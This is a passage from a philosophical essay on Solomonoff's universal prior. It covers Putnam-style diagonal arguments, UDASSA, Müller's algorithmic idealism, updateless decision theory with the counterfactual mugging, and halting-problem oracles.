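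The argument is especially awkward for the predictive reading. Defenders of this reading have a good reason to compare the mixture only with computable forecasters, because people can't build any others. But the mixture isn't computable, so people can't build it either.

### The semicomputable escape

At first sight, Solomonoff's and Levin's approach avoids this result by enlarging the class of forecasters until it includes the mixture. The same move works for ordinary functions on the whole numbers. No single program can compute every computable function that always returns an answer. Suppose a program U could, with U(i, n) as the value of function number i at n. Then the function g(n) = U(n, n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, so it would have some number k. But g(k) would then have to equal both U(k, k) and U(k, k) + 1, which is impossible.

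The contradiction goes away if the list also includes programs that sometimes run forever, because U(k, k) may then have no value. A universal Turing machine is a U whose list includes such programs.

Levin's version for probabilities admits every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. A mixture of all of these also belongs to the class and dominates every member. Putnam's construction no longer works directly on this mixture because it needs a bit whose probability is at most one half, and an estimate that only rises can show that a probability is above one half but never that it will stay below.

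Sterkenburg thinks the escape fails, because a forecaster has to supply the probability of the next bit, which is a ratio of two values of M. We can approximate each value from below, but the short proof described earlier shows that we can't approximate the ratio this way. So the universal predictor belongs to the class only if we classify forecasters by the probabilities they give to whole strings, rather than by their actual forecasts.

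We could enlarge the class further to include every predictor whose forecasts a computer can approach in the limit, even if we never know how close it has come. This class includes the universal predictor. But with a device that solves the halting problem, Putnam's procedure can calculate the forecasts of any predictor in the class and build a sequence which that predictor forecasts badly. So no member can match all the others. Sterkenburg adds that similar but still larger classes have the same problem.

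In practice, someone using the universal predictor must at some point stop calculating and announce a forecast. If a program can decide when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can, nobody has a usable method. Sterkenburg considers the reply that Solomonoff and Levin found the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions. He answers that one could equally call their definition unsatisfactory on both counts, and concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

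A defender can still value the universal predictor as an ideal. Yudkowsky compares Solomonoff's achievement to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess, which explained how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power. A computer did not beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon had made the problem clear. One reader of the dialogue found the comparison too generous because Solomonoff induction requires infinite computation, whereas Shannon's search through all possible games is finite, and he also described a cut-down version that could play reasonable chess.

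Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction offers much guidance as an ideal. For any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Advice to approximate it therefore rules out no computable method until someone explains which approximations are better. The theorem bounding log loss still shows that the universal predictor would be a very strong competitor, but it doesn't provide a way to make the forecasts.

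### Prediction without theories

Putnam also found it implausible that a rule could take us from observations to predictions without a "detour" through theory, an objection that would apply even to a predictor we could build. He preferred a method in which scientists propose hypotheses and then use the first one on their list that fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this method is no better off than the Bayesian approach, because any computable version of it faces the same diagonal argument.

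Solomonoff wrote in 1964 that his methods were "meant to bypass the explicit formulation of scientific laws" and to use past data directly to predict particular events.

This view leaves out some beliefs that a human can hold about the black box. Even if AIXI predicts the box's answers as well as the best human does, the human can also believe that the box solves the halting problem. One participant in 2010 observed that an agent with Solomonoff's prior doesn't represent anything like this, since all its beliefs are expectations about what it will sense. Dai saw this as a weakness, although he admitted that "this black box is a halting-problem oracle" is not technically a prediction of sensory experience. Someone else thought the problem would disappear once people explained what they meant by "believe", because the agent would quickly learn to trust the box.

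An agent can learn to trust the box without knowing what it is, and may care what it is even when its own observations will never reveal this. On the predictive reading, the prior isn't meant to provide that knowledge. Solomonoff described his problem as extrapolating a long sequence of symbols, and Yudkowsky's claim in 2010 was about how well AIXI would predict. He granted that in a world with such boxes, an agent that reasoned in symbolic logic might sometimes make better decisions, though not better predictions of what it would sense.

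## The view that the prior says what an agent should expect to experience

In 2010 the defender of swamping claimed that an agent soon stops using its original prior and works instead with evidence-based estimates of how probable various events are. One reply under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* was that making such estimates requires a notion of an event, which comes from the prior. Another comment said that the prior is used to evaluate things and doesn't determine what they are, but that talk of events happening refers to subjective anticipation, which in turn refers to the prior in a way that is far from straightforward. If either reply is right, evidence can't simply replace the prior.

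The defender answered that the prior only weakly influences these things, and that its influence fades as sensory data accumulate. The defender also denied that a prior limits what an agent can consider, since the agent can give a positive probability to any sequence of inputs.

That is true of sequences, but you can't tell from a list of sequences which of them contain rain. Suppose a camera has recorded 1,000 days, 300 of them rainy, and the last ten were dry. One agent treats all the days alike and gives rain a 30% chance tomorrow. Another expects weather to come in spells and gives it 5%. They have the same data, but they group the days differently because their priors differ. The example shows that estimates of events depend on the prior, but not that the disagreement lasts, since more data about spells would bring the two estimates closer.

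The objectors had pointed out that the estimate that supposedly replaces the prior also comes from the prior. The estimate is a ratio of the prior's values, and the evidence only determines which values to use.

The remark about anticipation suggests a different way to read the prior. To anticipate an experience is to expect to have it yourself, so you can be certain that somebody will win the lottery without anticipating a win. People's actual expectations are vague and change from one moment to the next, so they can't be what a precise prior describes. A related comment on LessWrong therefore connected the prior with normative anticipation, meaning what an agent should expect, and then explained reality itself as whatever we should expect. On this view, the prior's values are themselves the standard for what to expect, whereas on the predictive reading the prior produces forecasts that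 are judged by what happens. Two theories develop this view in detail.

### UDASSA

UDASSA stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", and the universal distribution is another name for the universal prior. Wei Dai proposed the theory in the late 1990s on the everything-list, an email list. According to Issa Rice's notes, *UDASSA*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano apparently reached the same idea independently in 2011. Dai told Christiano that it had been his main approach until he gave it up for a theory of decision-making, and Christiano added a note crediting him. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* leans towards reading the weights on possible worlds as how much we care about each one.

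Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* starts from the observer-moment, a stretch of someone's consciousness too short to contain any perceptible change. The absolute self-selection assumption is that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all observer-moments.

A random draw needs weights, and the universal prior provides them. We can imagine scanning a brain at one instant and encoding the scan in a standard format, which gives a string of bits, x. Then:

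weight of observer-moment x = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that output x

The probability of finding yourself in an observer-moment is proportional to this weight. Here x is the program's whole output, whereas the formula for M counted every output that begins with x. The shortest program usually contributes much of the sum, so Finney treats the weight as roughly 2^(−K(x)).

Finney suspects that the main programs first create a universe and then select an observer in it. Suppose our universe takes 1,000 bits to create, and two people in it take 100 and 103 bits to select. Their moments have weights of about 2^(−1100) and 2^(−1103), so you are eight times as likely to find yourself in the first person's moment as in the second's. Rice thinks this sounds "pretty crazy", because the two people may differ only in how easy they are to find. A person's weight would also change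 during a walk in the park, although nobody feels more real in one part of it than in another.

Unequal weights have the advantage of working even when a universe contains infinitely many observer-moments. A more common method gives each universe a probability and divides it equally among the observer-moments inside. This fails in the infinite case because infinitely many equal shares add up to either zero or infinity. Under UDASSA, observer-moments that are harder to specify get smaller weights, and the total is never more than one.

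Finney connects weights to expectations with a statement he admits is rather vague: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", where measure means weight. If one possible future has a high weight and another a low one, we should expect the first. For example, a program in which the sky turns green tomorrow for no reason must specify the date and the new colour. If that takes 40 extra bits, the moments in which someone remembers today and sees a green sky have about a trillionth of the weight of those in which they see the usual one.

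Taken literally, the statement seems to imply that you are probably a table or the number 3, which have much shorter descriptions than a person. Finney answers that we all know from sleep what it is like to be unconscious, and that in practice we should compare only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. This restriction is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the universal prior. Rice mentions that one could instead keep the number 3 in the comparison and use a utility function that ignores it.

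Finney argues that the universal prior is perhaps the only natural choice because it stays within a constant factor of any other distribution, including universal priors for other machines. This is true between universal priors, but for other distributions the bound may hold in only one direction. The constant can also matter a great deal for a single moment. If two machines can each run the other's programs after a 10-bit translator, the weights they give each person in the example may differ by a factor of up to 2^10. The odds between the two people can then change by a factor of up to 2^20, or about a million, which is more than enough to reverse the 8-to-1 odds.

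### Doubts about the case for UDASSA

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the claim that the universal prior is a good prior from the claim that it helps with questions about which observer one is. He is open to the first and more sceptical of the second. UDASSA's implications depend on what the shortest programs for our experiences look like, and he thinks we have almost no idea.

Advocates of this view usually share Finney's assumption that these programs simulate a world and then extract someone's observations from it. Carlsmith finds this plausible, but a computer may be able to compress a person's experiences in many other ways, most of which don't come to mind.

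One argument for the assumption is that we are observers in an external world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, so its best programs must contain that world. Carlsmith thinks this comes close to begging the question, because someone who doubts the conclusion would not grant both premises. The second premise also goes beyond the convergence theorem, which is about forecasts, because programs with quite different internal workings can produce the same forecasts.

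Advocates also assume that each program has one part that specifies the world and a separate part that specifies the observer, so they can hold the first part fixed and compare observers by the length of the second. Carlsmith is less sure of this, because a short program might use the same bits for both, for example by treating the code for the laws of physics as the coordinates of a place. Specifying an observer there would then take hardly any extra bits.

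His other complaint is about metaphysics. Finney assumes that only information objects exist, including numbers, universes and observer-moments. Christiano's 2011 version begins with someone who uses Solomonoff induction and finds that the simplest explanation of their experiences is a lawful universe with their sense organs somewhere inside it. Most people conclude that the universe is real. Christiano skips this step and takes a probability distribution over possible experiences as basic. He has described the approach as solipsistic because it applies the prior directly to a subjective state rather than to a world and a location in it.

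Carlsmith finds almost no argument for these views in what Finney and Christiano wrote about UDASSA, and he points out that one can use the universal prior without them, by supposing only that some computable process produces one's observations. He would prefer to drop the self-selection assumption and just do Solomonoff induction. This is a fair criticism of how people have presented UDASSA, but Solomonoff induction only forecasts the data an agent will receive, while UDASSA is also meant to give the probability that the agent would be in its present moment at all.

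### Algorithmic idealism

The physicist Markus Müller arrived at a similar view from quantum theory. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated version of his article in *Foundations of Physics*, explains the view without most of the mathematics, and his 2020 paper in *Quantum* contains the proofs.

In a double-slit experiment, the quantum state lets us predict where to expect a particle on the screen, but not which slit it goes through. Müller follows Berghofer, who regards quantum probabilities as objective facts about what someone should believe they will experience next. Müller wants a theory that determines what a person should expect to experience next in every case, including those where someone copies or simulates the person and ordinary physics gives no answer.

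His first postulate is that there is a set of self states, the patterns that one can be at a given moment. A person's self state determines everything there is to say about them at that moment, including all inferences about their past and future. So a person has no basic location in a world.

According to the second postulate, your present self state x will be followed by a different one, y, and the change will seem to you like the outcome of a random experiment. State y has an objective probability, which is how strongly you should expect y if you knew x. A universal method of induction gives this probability.

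We normally use induction to predict what will happen under the laws of nature. Müller makes induction itself the law, so what happens to you next has exactly the probability that ideal induction would assign given your present self state. You usually couldn't calculate that probability, because nobody knows their own self state completely.

His simplest version, the bit model, uses Solomonoff induction. The self states are finite strings of bits, and state x always changes to x0 or x1. The probability of changing to x1 is M(x1) ÷ M(x), rescaled to make up for programs that stall. If we treat the toy machine from earlier as universal, an agent in state "1" moves to "11" with probability 9/13 and to "10" with probability 4/13.

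After a run of n ones, the chance of a zero is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, because a program that outputs n ones and then a zero has to specify n, which takes about K(n) bits. This chance is on the order of 1/n for most n, but it is larger when n has an unusually short description, as 2^20 does.

Another machine would give different numbers. Müller therefore considers all universal machines at once and accepts only the predictions that hold for every one of them. This removes the arbitrary choice of machine, but it leaves the bit model with no definite probability for the next experience, which the theory was meant to provide. For any particular finite state, we can build one universal machine that makes a 1 nearly certain to come next and another that makes it very unlikely. The machines do agree about what happens in the long run.

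### How an external world appears

Müller thinks that agents will typically seem to live in a world with simple probabilistic laws, even though he does not postulate such a world. The argument has two parts.

He first considers agents whose past already looks like life in such a world. A self state needn't belong to anything conscious, and his example is the Earth. Its self state is a string recording roughly what is in each cube, a billionth of a metre wide, within a kilometre of sea level. The string includes descriptions of fossils, photographs of the sky and physics books. A team of scientists with enough computing power could work out the relevant laws from it and predict how it will change. By the convergence theorem, Solomonoff induction would make the same predictions in the long run if a computable process governs the changes. Being the Earth's self state would therefore be like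 being part of the physical world.

This leaves open why an agent's past would look lawful in the first place. The usual theorem says that if a computable process μ generates the data, then M's forecasts converge to those of μ. In algorithmic idealism no outside process generates the data, because M itself gives the chances. Müller therefore needs a theorem in the other direction, which he calls inverse Solomonoff induction. If each bit arrives with the probability that M gives it, then for every computable μ:

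chance that M's forecasts converge to those of μ ≥ 2^(−K(μ))

The mixture form of the prior shows why. Leaving aside the missing probability, drawing a sequence from a mixture is the same as picking one component, with probability equal to its weight, and then drawing the sequence from that component. The process μ is one component, with weight roughly 2^(−K(μ)). If we pick μ, the usual theorem applies and M's forecasts converge to those of μ.

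A process with a 10-bit description thus has a chance of at least 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description at least about one in a billion. Each extra bit halves this minimum. As in Hutter's theory, the description must cover both the world and the person's place in it.

Once the forecasts have converged, we can pretend that the agent is part of the computation that produces μ. This computation starts in a simple state, as our universe seems to have done at the Big Bang, and contains much besides the agent. We can use its other parts to explain the agent's experiences, for example by saying that a falling brick caused the pain in someone's foot. Müller regards the computation as a very convenient fiction and does not claim that any machine runs it.

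The theorem does not imply that our experiences should be simple. Tossing a fair coin is a simple process, but a typical record of 1,000 tosses has no description much shorter than 1,000 bits. We observe roughly the same thing in the world, where simple laws have complicated results.

The theorem gives a minimum probability for each process separately. These minimums may add up to well under one, which would leave some probability that an agent never settles into a computable world. The result makes lawful worlds possible and favours the simpler ones, but the claim that agents "typically" settle into such worlds needs a further argument.

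The bit model is also unrealistic, because every state contains a full record of the earlier ones, so agents never forget anything. Müller calls it preliminary and is working on a version that allows forgetting. He expects an agent to remain in its apparent world as long as it remembers enough about that world, but he has not yet proved this.

Müller argues that other people usually share our world, although his approach starts from one agent's states and so may look as solipsistic as Christiano's. Suppose your friend Bob appears in your world and his brain encodes a self state. Your world's laws give probabilities for how that brain will change, and the second postulate gives probabilities for what Bob will experience. If his state contains enough information about the world, induction from it will recover the same laws, and the two sets of probabilities will nearly agree. So if you will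 probably see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, Bob will probably see it rise too. The probabilities can differ when his state contains too little information.

### Absolute weights and chances of the next state

UDASSA and algorithmic idealism both use the universal prior to work out what an agent should expect, but they use it differently. UDASSA weights all observer-moments together, with no special role for time, so you can be more likely to be in one than in another. The second postulate of algorithmic idealism gives the probability of each possible next state, given your present one.

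We can't turn UDASSA's weights into such chances just by dividing the weight of a possible next moment by that of the present one. Suppose that your present moment takes 103 bits to select, and that two possible next moments take 100 and 102 bits. Their weights are 8 times and 2 times that of the present moment, and neither number can be a probability. If these are the only candidates, we can divide each weight by their total and get 80% and 20%, but we first have to specify which moments are candidates. Finney raises the question of whether you are first one object and then another, and deliberately leaves it unanswered.

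The bit model avoids this difficulty because the only possible successors of x are x0 and x1, and their M-values never add up to more than M(x). In the bit model, we can also calculate the chance of reaching x from the empty string, but Müller's chances of moving between states don't by themselves give the chance that you were in x. Müller also imagines a version with forgetting, in which an agent moves among the self states and visits each infinitely often. If the agent visited some states more often than others, their long-run frequencies would act much like absolute weights.

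### Predictions that nobody else can check

Some of Müller's predictions are private. For example, the theory is meant to determine whether a dying patient should expect to wake up in a computer simulation of her brain. Nobody else could find out whether she did, because the simulated person would say yes even if the patient had died and a new person had received her memories. A critic may question the value of such a prediction.

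Müller replies that one theory should make both public and private predictions. Correct public predictions would then be evidence for the private ones. He compares his method to ordinary science, which also uses past data to predict the future, and says it is arguably the simplest way to extend science to unusual cases.

We accept claims of this sort when a well-tested theory implies them, as when physicists describe the inside of a black hole. But the fact that Müller's theory agrees with public evidence supports it less than it may seem to. The convergence theorem holds for every computable physics, so the theory would also have agreed in the long run with very different laws. A rival theory could combine all of ordinary physics with the claim that the patient experiences nothing after her death. Both theories would fit everything other people can record equally well, and only a judgement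 about simplicity would favour Müller's.

Müller does name some ways the theory could fail a public test. It might predict large fluctuations in the laws of nature, which nobody has observed. Quantum experiments provide a harder test. Measurements on pairs of entangled particles show correlations that classical theories can't explain if influences travel no faster than light, so they would count against the theory if it predicted purely classical observations. Müller has a preliminary result that agents in his theory may sometimes see such correlations without being able to send signals faster than light, although he says it still rests on too many assumptions.

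## The view that the prior is part of an agent's preferences

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai gives a weight to each possible world and asks what the weights mean. He considers four answers and finds a difficulty with each.

| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight measures | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | Belief that this world is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive |
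| All of them | Belief that one is in this world | Before observing anything, we have no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| Some more than others | How real this world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All of them | How much the agent cares about this world | It seems arbitrary which worlds to care about |

Dai thinks arbitrariness is the main problem for all four. A prior is supposed to express total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. For example, a universal prior depends on a choice of universal machine that the agent's observations could not have settled. Evolution may have given us useful expectations at birth, but Dai argues that we can trust them only to the extent that evolution worked like Bayesian updating, in which case evolution needed a prior too.

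He leans towards the answer about caring because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits that this may only add another hard problem to the existing ones about values, "where it may never be solved".

Caring can take the place of belief because of how a prior enters into decisions:

value of an action = sum over all worlds of (weight of the world × utility of the action's result there)

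Suppose you lose 10 points if you get drenched and 2 if you carry an umbrella, and rainy worlds have a total weight of 0.3. Without the umbrella you lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average, so taking it is better. The decision is the same whether the 0.3 is your degree of belief that it will rain or the share of your concern that goes to the versions of you in rainy worlds. Only the products of weight and utility matter, so halving a world's weight and doubling every utility in it would never change a choice.

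One commenter asked about an altruist who sees a coin land tails but still cares about people in the worlds where it landed heads. Her near-certainty that it landed tails in her own world therefore can't be a lack of concern for the heads worlds. The suggested answer was that a probability also reflects how much she can influence each world. If nothing she does after seeing tails can affect the heads worlds, she can ignore them however much she cares about them.

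### Whether an agent needs predictions

If the prior expresses values, prediction may be less basic than it seems. In 2010, one participant pointed out that predictions are not directly about value, and doubted that the human concept of prediction has a place in a foundational decision theory. Dai agreed, and said he had argued about prediction only because Yudkowsky seemed to regard predictions of sensory experience as fundamental.

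Someone else objected that an agent can't choose without "what-if" predictions about the consequences of its actions. The first participant granted that choosing might require prediction, but thought some consequences lie in the past or in other possible worlds. The objector answered that effects always come after their causes.

The disagreement was partly about the word "consequence". The objector was right that an agent must work out what follows from each option. But the agent can do this without first predicting what it will see next, and what follows may include events in worlds it will never observe.

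### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed a way of choosing that takes such consequences into account. It became known as updateless decision theory, and Dai gave up UDASSA in favor of it.

Dai describes the agent as a program that takes everything it remembers and observes as input and outputs a decision. The agent cares about how certain other programs run, and one of these may be our universe. If several of them contain the agent and give it the same input, it produces the same output in all of them. A program that predicts the agent accurately will also match that output. The agent chooses the output with the best results across all the programs, giving each program its original weight.

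Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version that chooses a whole policy, which is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. For each policy f, the agent calculates:

expected utility of f = sum over possible histories of (probability of the history if the agent follows f × utility of the history)

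The agent chooses the best policy once, before looking at its input, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it receives. The policy can prescribe an umbrella under dark clouds and none under a clear sky, so the agent responds to what it sees even though its weights never change.

In most situations, an agent that doesn't update acts like one that does. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. The agent wants the best average log score over all the orders in which the balls can be drawn.

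The probability of a second red ball that the agent states after a first red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those, so the best probability to state is 4/9. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It also divides the weights of the remaining orders by their total, but this divides the value of every option by the same number, so it can't change which option is best.

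### The counterfactual mugging

The two methods disagree when an agent's response to one observation affects worlds where the agent observes something else. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. You first hear of this when Omega tells you the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

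| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average by the original prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 under the original prior. Once you update on tails, the heads case no longer counts and paying loses $100. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't gain by building a reputation.

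If you had known about the game before the toss, you would gladly have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused to pay, and you would then have paid. An updateless agent pays without a contract. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends refusing. So does evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action is evidence for.

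The result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Paying has the higher average payoff as long as Omega's predictions are correct more than 50.5% of the time. With a perfect predictor, paying is still better if you keep just under 1% of your concern on the heads world, because $10,000 is a hundred times as much as $100.

One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I predicted that you would refuse." You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Another replied that the coin has already landed tails, so paying can't get you the $10,000. That is true in the tails world, but it settles whether to pay only for someone who no longer cares about the heads world.

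A symmetrical version from a later discussion makes refusing look worse. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to end up with $9,900. Someone who ignores the other outcome always refuses, because paying now doesn't affect whether they get the $10,000, and so they end up with nothing. A commenter proposed this case in reply to a critic who saw no inconsistency in an agent that doesn't care about the selves it might have been. The commenter could not think of a case in which such an agent is certain to get more.

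### A prior that experience never replaces

The mugging is a counterexample to the 2010 claim that an agent with enough experience no longer depends on its original prior. However certain the updateless agent becomes that the coin landed tails, it still gives the heads world half the total weight when it decides.

Another case from the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* shows how two such agents can disagree permanently. No-mega is as honest as Omega, but gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p, and otherwise contains Omega, who plays the usual game. Paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average, and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better if p is less than about 0.33.

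Suppose two updateless agents open identical boxes, one having started with p = 0.1 and the other with p = 0.5. Both find Omega and learn that the coin landed tails. They have the same evidence and agree that No-mega isn't there, but the first pays and the second refuses. More evidence won't make them act alike, because each chose its policy using its original weights.

Updateless agents can still agree about ordinary forecasts. In the urn game, the policy's response to an observation affects only the worlds where that observation occurs, so shared evidence can lead these agents to agree just as it does under ordinary updating. The original prior still influences their choices when an action also affects worlds that the evidence has ruled out.

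In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai wrote that an ordinary Bayesian agent could not see that updating is sometimes the wrong thing to do. The mugging is the kind of case that supports him, but it is about decisions and gives no reason to think that updating leads to false beliefs about the coin.

### Whether caring makes belief arbitrary

One commenter asked whether, if we can choose which worlds to care about, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste. The reply was that choosing the initial weights would be a job for moral philosophy, as choosing utilities already is. Believing something would still not make it true, and the right decisions would follow from the weights.

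The commenter wasn't satisfied and asked why we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as we wish, since worlds that obey simple laws allow terrible things to happen to us. There are infinitely many worlds where we get what we wish, but also infinitely many where a person succeeds by covering their skin in red paint, and infinitely many where patterns break whenever someone relies on them.

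The defender of the caring view replied that people don't in fact have such preferences. Suppose someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real and that you had to act on how much you care about each. If you would go on behaving much as before, rather than spend all your money on lottery tickets, perhaps you already care more about simple worlds. The commenter called this a good point and promised to think about it.

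The lottery test isn't decisive. You may keep your money because you expect to lose, and the objector can say that this expectation is a belief about the world, not a matter of concern. The reply also doesn't work against anyone who really does care mostly about the red-paint worlds. We can tell them that their behaviour will fail in the worlds we care about, but they may accept this and change nothing. Dai's defence is that preferences aren't completely arbitrary, because people can change them in response to moral arguments, though he thinks these arguments are generally much weaker than arguments about rationality.

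### Whether caring explains the success of induction

Another reason the commenter favoured simple worlds was that doing so works. He had tried wishful thinking when he was younger, and it had failed. Someone else asked what to make of coins having landed heads about half the time, and whether the caring view requires giving up the idea that such regularities mean anything.

On the caring view, every past that could have happened did happen to someone. Some people remember coins that behaved chaotically and wishes that came true. An agent that cares mostly about simple worlds will plan for the regularities it has seen to continue, because it cares most about the worlds where they do. This explains why the agent relies on induction, but not why its own past was orderly, since caring about orderly worlds didn't put it in one.

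One suggestion was that "because it works" might be how it feels to care about simple worlds. This explains the feeling but not the record of success. A defender of this view can say that no further explanation exists, because all the records are equally real. But someone who believes in only one world doesn't have a complete explanation either, because their weights make an orderly world probable without explaining where the weights came from, which is a question in Dai's table.

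### The argument in 2026

*Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) begins with a man who gives a 50% probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room. Matolcsi thinks this estimate is wrong in some important sense, and not just a matter of taste like preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate. He looks for a definition of probability that would explain why.

He argues that a universal prior is inadequate because on some universal machine the program for "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is very short. The usual reply is that unlimited evidence would make predictions based on different machines converge, but he has to decide whether to open the door using the limited evidence he has now.

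He then tries defining probability by the odds at which someone would bet either way. This works well for rain. But suppose you must choose between $1 if there is no hyperinflation in the next ten years and $10 if there is. Ten dollars won't buy much during hyperinflation, so your choice depends on both how likely you think hyperinflation is and how much the money would be worth to you. We can infer only the product of the probability and the value from your bet, as in the formula for the value of an action.

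To avoid this, Matolcsi imagines betting on whether a happy planet appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects its value. Even this bet fails when the question is whether we live in a simulation, because we would have to say whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. He concludes that probabilities are useful for everyday questions, and that for stranger ones we should ask which action has better consequences across all the worlds we care about.

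One reader objected that this criticizes some definitions of probability, not probability in general. How likely something is and how one would bet on it seem to be different ideas, even if they lead to the same numbers. The objection is fair, and Matolcsi's proposal still needs weights for the worlds.

He supplies some in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026). He rejects Scott Garrabrant's proposal to care about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity, which would bring back something close to the universal prior. He thinks simplicity appeals to us because we have already seen physics succeed, so putting it into the prior is cheating. He gives simplicity about 0.1% of his concern and the rest to worlds that stand out in other ways, for example by being dramatic or beautiful.

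He still ends up acting mostly as if the world is simple. It looks simple, so he can directly help the worlds he values for their simplicity. He can help the dramatic ones only if influence over them somehow comes from acting well in simple surroundings, perhaps because a god is selecting helpers there. He gives this idea a weight of 0.1% and cuts it to a quarter because it is contrived. The comparison is then:

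- simple worlds: 0.1%
- all the others: 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or about 0.025%

The other worlds therefore account for about a fifth of his influence on what he values. He lowers this to about 1%, mainly because he has no idea how to help them. He admits that the numbers are more or less made up.

Matolcsi gives the most developed answer to the worry about induction. His answer is that observation changes where he can do good, and so what he should do, without changing what he cares about. But this depends on his judgement that stories linking drama to simple surroundings deserve very little weight, and someone who judged them differently could reach a different conclusion from the same observations.

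Another post, *PSA* (2026), calls the caring view "a bit unmotivated", since intuitively probabilities, or existence itself, shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences. It favors dropping the weights and adding up what happens in all the infinitely many worlds, using numbers for which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. It concedes that such a sum seems to depend on the order of its terms. The only principled order may be one that a universal machine provides, and then we would again have to choose the machine.

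## Observations that no program can generate

Whether we read the universal prior as a prior over worlds or as a way of predicting data matters most when the world contains something that no program can compute. The usual example is the black box from the 2010 discussion, which solves the halting problem by correctly reporting whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever.

No program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always predict correctly whether a program stops or runs forever. We could then write a program C that runs H on C's own text and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H answers "stops", C runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", C stops. H is wrong about C either way, so H can't exist. A box that did give the right answers could settle, for example, Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. We would write a short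 program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes, then ask the box whether that program ever stops.

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens give us such a box as a free sample, which answers one question an hour and which we may not open. Our scientists test it every way they can and find no evidence against the aliens' claim. In *Re: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), Hal Finney asked how well we could test it, since the aliens might only have found a fast method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Dai (2005), under the same title, replied that we could use the box to search for a proof that such a method exists or that it doesn't. We could also give it hard problems built around solutions we already knew. These tests would expose a crude fake, but an ordinary computer with the answers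 stored in it could pass any finite number of them.

### Zero for the box, more than zero for its answers

On the world reading, a box that really solves the halting problem has a prior probability of zero, because a program that computed a universe containing one would itself solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Updating can't raise that probability. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, concluded that we should not base a theory of everything that exists on this prior unless we are certain that such boxes are impossible. He also noted that the prior itself is uncomputable. If its weights determined what we experience, an uncomputable formula would already be affecting us.

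An agent with this prior believes it is in a universe where the box is a fake that has been right so far. Each correct answer rules out some possible fakes but never all of them, so the agent remains certain that the box will eventually fail, however many answers it gets right.

On the predictive reading, the agent can still give the next answer a positive probability, whatever it is, because every finite list of answers has a program that prints it. The agent can do this while giving zero probability to the box being genuine, because that claim concerns infinitely many answers.

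Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, discusses a simpler example of the same thing. After n black ravens and none of any other colour, Laplace's rule gives the next k ravens a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1) of all being black. After 1,000 black ravens, these are the results:

| Ravens still to come | Probability that all of them are black |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.999 |
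| 1,000 | about 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.001 |
| infinitely many | 0 |

After seeing many black ravens, someone who uses Laplace's rule will confidently expect the next one to be black, but however many they see, they will give "all ravens are black" a probability of zero. Hutter regards this as a defect. The universal prior avoids it here because, if each black raven is recorded as a 1, a short program can print the whole sequence by printing 1s forever. But the universal prior has the same defect when no program can print the sequence of observations.

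To see this for the box, number all programs and let the box answer for each in turn, with 1 for "stops" and 0 for "runs forever". After n correct answers:

probability that the next m answers are also correct = M(first n + m correct answers) ÷ M(first n correct answers)

This is positive for every m, but it falls towards zero as m grows, as it does for every sequence that no program generates.

The universal predictor still forecasts the answers very well. Suppose that 412,037 of the first million programs stop. Writing this number down takes only 20 bits. A program that contains the number can run all million programs in parallel until that many have stopped, then print 1 for those and 0 for the rest. If its other instructions take 1,000 bits, M gives the whole list a probability of at least 2^(−1020). The predictor's total log loss over a million answers is therefore at most 1,020 bits,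 or about a thousandth of a bit per answer. Doubling the number of questions adds only about one bit to this limit.

This supports Yudkowsky's 2010 claim that AIXI would predict the box as well as any human. No computer could make these forecasts, because M is uncomputable.

### Adding the missing worlds

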